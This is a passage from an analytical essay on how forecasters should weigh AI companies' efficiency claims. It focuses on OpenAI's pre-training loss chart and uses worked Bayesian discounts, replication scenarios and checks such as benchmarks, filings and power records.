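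These four famous cases aren't a proper sample, so we can't calculate a percentage from them. In two of them, though, the measurement was roughly right and the conclusion people drew from it was wrong. It seems sensible to give OpenAI's numbers perhaps an 85% or 90% probability of being accurate, and any particular explanation of them a much lower one.

### Would OpenAI have published the chart anyway?

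A company figure is good evidence only if the company would have been less likely to publish it if it were misleading. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks a figure is equally likely to be fair or misleading. If the company would publish a fair figure 90% of the time and a misleading one 30% of the time, publication has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the figure is fair to 75%. If the company would publish a flattering figure whether or not it was misleading, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

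OpenAI seems unlikely to have made up the figures. Many of its employees must know the true losses, and a false chart would embarrass a company that wants its rivals to adopt the same measure. Publication also had a drawback, which Pachocki describes as giving competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But investors were worried about OpenAI's revenue growth that month, so a chart showing rapid progress was convenient.

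Selective reporting is a more realistic worry. Suppose a company tries a method that has no effect on ten tests, and each result varies by about 20% through chance. The best of the ten will typically show a gain of about 36%. If the company publishes only that result, it will mislead readers even though the measurement is real.

OpenAI probably didn't choose this test after seeing the results, because it was relying on this measure well before 2026. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an interview with the team that trained that model, quotes someone calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" set and still the best one they had. A *held-out* set is text kept back from training for use as a test. Someone on the team also joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code.

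The chart isn't uniformly flattering either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A company trying to boast would be unlikely to highlight that, although the long flat stretch makes the recent fall look more dramatic.

### Ranking the available checks

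The table lists the main checks on an efficiency claim, from those that can establish the most to those that can establish the least.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication at realistic scale | whether the gain exists and how large it is | larger scales and other uses |
| Open weights | a finished model's speed, memory use and test scores | what its training cost |
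| Standard benchmarks such as MLPerf | speed on a fixed task under common rules | other tasks, and results the company kept back |
| Published code | how the method works, and any flaws in its tests | the size of the gain, until someone runs the code |
| Securities filings | total spending, with legal liability for false statements | what each model cost |
| Power and chip-purchase records | the most compute a company could have used | what it used the compute for |
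| Physical limits | that some claims are impossible | whether a possible claim is true |

The best source to check first depends on the claim. A forecaster who wants to know a company's total compute spending should start with a securities filing, because open weights don't show what the company spent. Filings are most reliable on past spending. Statements about the future deserve less trust, since US law protects many corporate forecasts that come with suitable warnings.

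MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality or how fast it answers requests. Companies have to follow common rules, and other entrants can examine their submissions. But companies also tune their systems heavily for the test and choose which results to enter, so an ordinary customer will often get slower performance.

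Chipmakers' specifications show why independent measurements matter. AMD advertised a peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second for its MI300X chip, 32% more than the 989 trillion Nvidia advertised for the H100. SemiAnalysis timed the chips on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI, for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark*, published in December 2024. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion, 14% less than the H100's roughly 720 trillion. Neither company had lied, because a peak speed is a theoretical maximum. Much of AMD's problem was its software, which it could improve, so the result applies only to the software of that time.

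Power records can set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can run about 71,000 chips. At peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a claim to have trained a model there with 10^27 FLOP in that time must be false. The same records are little help in checking a claim to have used very little compute, because a company with a huge power supply can still run a small training job.

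When a company or institute publishes its raw data, outsiders can at least redo the analysis. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since one plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Errors that affect every model alike can leave the trend unchanged, which is a reason to trust the shape of OpenAI's curve more than any comparison of its level with another company's.

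The strongest checks are not available for that curve because OpenAI did not release the test code or the weights of its leading base models. OpenAI could let an auditor rerun the test under a confidentiality agreement, which would settle whether the numbers are right but would not explain why they fell.

The closest thing to a replication came from a competitor, Anthropic, whose loss curve Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable. METR also widened its estimate of OpenAI's acceleration to between 4 and 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

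### Why the loss might have fallen faster

OpenAI's curve got steeper, which is surprising because scaling laws imply that it should flatten when compute grows steadily. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes power laws under which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so the absolute reductions get smaller.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would also have had plenty of unused room to enlarge its training runs by then. gw thinks this should be the default explanation unless someone offers a better one, and that METR was wrong to leave it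 out. The commenter is anonymous and doesn't claim to be certain, but the dates fit. If the explanation is right, the gain from catching up would not repeat.

Better training data could also be responsible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, roughly a 300,000th of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so the proportions may differ for leading models. OpenAI could also have simply put more code into its training mix, which would make its models better at predicting code without necessarily improving them at anything else.

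AI may also have done some of the research. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a burst of new pre-training methods as early as 2027, and a similar process may already have begun. Researchers would still need chips to test these ideas. METR estimates that AI itself caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute to make use of its more productive researchers, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast, so a lab whose AI systems produce many more ideas has a good reason to order more chips.

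Finally, part of the acceleration might come from how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that Ord is right but notes that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also distort the curve. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.50 per token, or 500 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.526. That increase would cancel more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the early part of the curve is too flat and the ratio of 7.1 is too high.

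METR's researchers have also looked at why two broad capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A model that reasons better over many steps can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its full reports.

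For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes the same point that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all.

### What the loss can show about compute

A forecaster can use the corrected Chinchilla formula to roughly convert a fall in loss into compute, but only if they know how much of the starting loss was avoidable. Under the formula, the avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.178 when a developer splits its compute well between model size and training text. The avoidable loss can't be read from OpenAI's chart, because nobody knows how low the loss on its code could go.

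The next table tries three invented starting values. "Effective compute" combines the amount of compute with how efficiently the developer uses it.

| Avoidable loss at the start | Growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 61 times |

The same year of progress could mean anything from a 2.6-fold to a 61-fold increase. The formula also comes from ordinary text and much smaller models, so the true uncertainty is larger.

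The middle column is odder. The early part of OpenAI's curve corresponds to growth of at most 1.5 times a year, yet across the industry efficiency alone has been improving about threefold a year, and compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold. Either the company was making very little progress in pre-training, as gw believes, or the measurement misses some of it. The ratio of 7.1 therefore reflects slow early growth as much as fast later growth.

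Even if outsiders knew the growth in effective compute, they couldn't tell how much came from extra chips and how much from better methods. An eightfold gain could come from eight times the hardware or from better methods alone. The first would raise a forecast of chip sales and the second would lower it, at least until customers respond to cheaper models. The chart also leaves out inference, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

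The figure is weak evidence against a collapse in demand for training chips. Pre-training still produces better models, so the labs have little reason to stop paying for large runs, and Raschka expects them to keep investing.

Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help, and the explanations above suggest several kinds. Training FLOP for each model would let a forecaster separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Davidson wants companies to report how well their new methods work on an older model's compute budget, which would show how much of the gain depends on scale. Results on a second private test set, ideally one that isn't about code, would show whether the improvement is general. If OpenAI measured loss per character instead of per token, changes of tokenizer wouldn't affect the comparison.

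### A worked discount

Suppose a company announces that its new method gets the same result with a fifth of the compute. It publishes no code, and nobody has repeated the test. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

A forecaster might give a 15% chance that the fivefold gain holds in full, a 50% chance that the real gain is 1.5 times, and a 35% chance that there is no gain. The geometric average is

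5^0.15 × 1.5^0.50 × 1^0.35 ≈ 1.56

or about 1.6 times. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, that is ln 1.56 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.40 years, or some five months of ordinary progress. Taken at face value, the claim would have been worth almost 18 months.

Efficiency gains multiply, so their geometric average suits this purpose and converts directly into time. A forecaster who wants the expected compute per task should average the compute instead. The three cases need 20%, 67% and 100% of the old compute, for a weighted average of 71%, equivalent to a 1.4-fold gain.

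These probabilities are more favorable to the company than the retest results were. With a 12% chance of the full gain, a 28% chance of the partial gain and a 60% chance of no gain, the geometric average falls to 1.36, or a little over three months of progress. The more favorable probabilities might suit a company whose earlier claims held up, or one that already uses the method in an expensive product.

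Now suppose an independent group tries to replicate the result. The forecaster has to decide in advance how likely each outcome would be:

| Measured gain | If the full gain is real | If the real gain is 1.5 times | If there is no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 times | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| 1.2 to 4 times | 15% | 60% | 13% |
| Less than 1.2 times | 5% | 30% | 85% |

The forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the matching entry and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If the replication measures at least a fourfold gain, the chance that the full gain is real rises from 15% to 68%.

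| Measured gain | Chance of this result | Chance the full gain is real | New estimate | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 times | 18% | 68% | 3.3 times | 13 months |
| 1.2 to 4 times | 37% | 6% | 1.5 times | 5 months |
| Less than 1.2 times | 46% | 2% | 1.2 times | 2 months |

One good replication is worth eight months of progress, far more than any amount of extra press coverage. A failed one subtracts only three months, because the forecaster had already discounted most of the claim. The three outcomes, weighted by probability, average to the original five months, as the belief-movement test requires of a rational forecaster.

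The effect on hardware demand is smaller and could be positive or negative. If the elasticity of demand is between 0.7 and 1.5, a gain of 1.56 times would leave hardware demand between 12% lower and 25% higher than without it. Much of the gain may already be in the forecast. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency will triple each year already expects further discoveries, and should revise the forecast only for the part of the gain that exceeds that expectation.

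### The danger of missing a real break

A forecaster who discounts everything will be slow to notice when a trend changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models, so dismissing the first ones as hype was a bad mistake.

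A forecaster can discount a claim without dismissing it. In the worked example, the forecaster kept a 15% chance that the whole claim was true, and a single good replication raised that to 68%. A second, equally good and independent, would raise it to 95% and the estimated gain to 4.7 times. If replications take a few months each, the forecaster would be nearly convinced within a year. Somebody who believed every claim in full would have been right sooner in this case, but would also have wrongly believed Sakana's claim of a hundredfold speed-up.

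The delay does matter to someone who must act before the evidence arrives, such as a company signing a ten-year power contract. The company should consider the 15% as well as the average. For example, it could choose a contract that it can enlarge or cancel, even if its best estimate of demand has hardly changed.

Epoch AI's method is also a better way to look for a break in a trend than judging a chart by eye. A bent line will nearly always fit past data better than a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI therefore fitted each candidate curve to the early data only, used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. On the three measures where progress had accelerated, the best curve used separate lines for reasoning models and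 other models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact speed of progress remained uncertain. The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where it is easy to train models because a computer can check their answers.

A forecaster can apply the same test to OpenAI's loss by writing down two predictions now. If the new rate continues, the loss of OpenAI's best base model should fall by about another 0.08 in the six months to May 2027, compared with about 0.01 at the old rate. If gw's explanation is right, the fall should be somewhere in between, because progress would slow once the backlog of research runs out. OpenAI's unreleased internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which slightly favours continued progress, but OpenAI chose to show that result and might not have shown a worse one.

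Suppose the forecaster had given a 20% chance that pre-training had entered a lasting period of faster progress. The chart might warrant a likelihood ratio of 2, because a one-off catch-up would have produced a similar curve. That raises the probability to 33%. If the next two models both stay close to the steeper line, and each result warrants a ratio of 3, the probability reaches 82%. The forecaster would then have accepted the break after three pieces of evidence, without relying on OpenAI's explanation of its cause.

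### Small steps and large ones

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, studied how forecasters changed their minds during a multi-year tournament on geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large changes.

This doesn't prove that small steps make forecasters more accurate. The people who took them also made better initial forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers knew more about the subject and looked at more information. Someone who starts with a bad forecast and copies only the small steps will stay wrong for longer. Geopolitical questions may also suit small steps unusually well, because many are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and the chance of that often falls a little each day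 it doesn't happen. News about AI hardware is less gradual, so it may call for larger revisions.

A large revision is right when the evidence would be very surprising under the old view. If anyone can download a model and run it on a tenth of the usual memory, a forecaster has no reason to spread the update over six months. Forecasters should also correct errors in the forecast itself all at once, as Cotra rightly did with her estimate of compute per dollar. If an audited filing contradicts a guess about a company's spending, it should replace most of the guess immediately.

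A large fall in share prices doesn't meet this standard by itself, and neither do ten articles about the same company chart. The articles all rest on one measurement, so the forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence.
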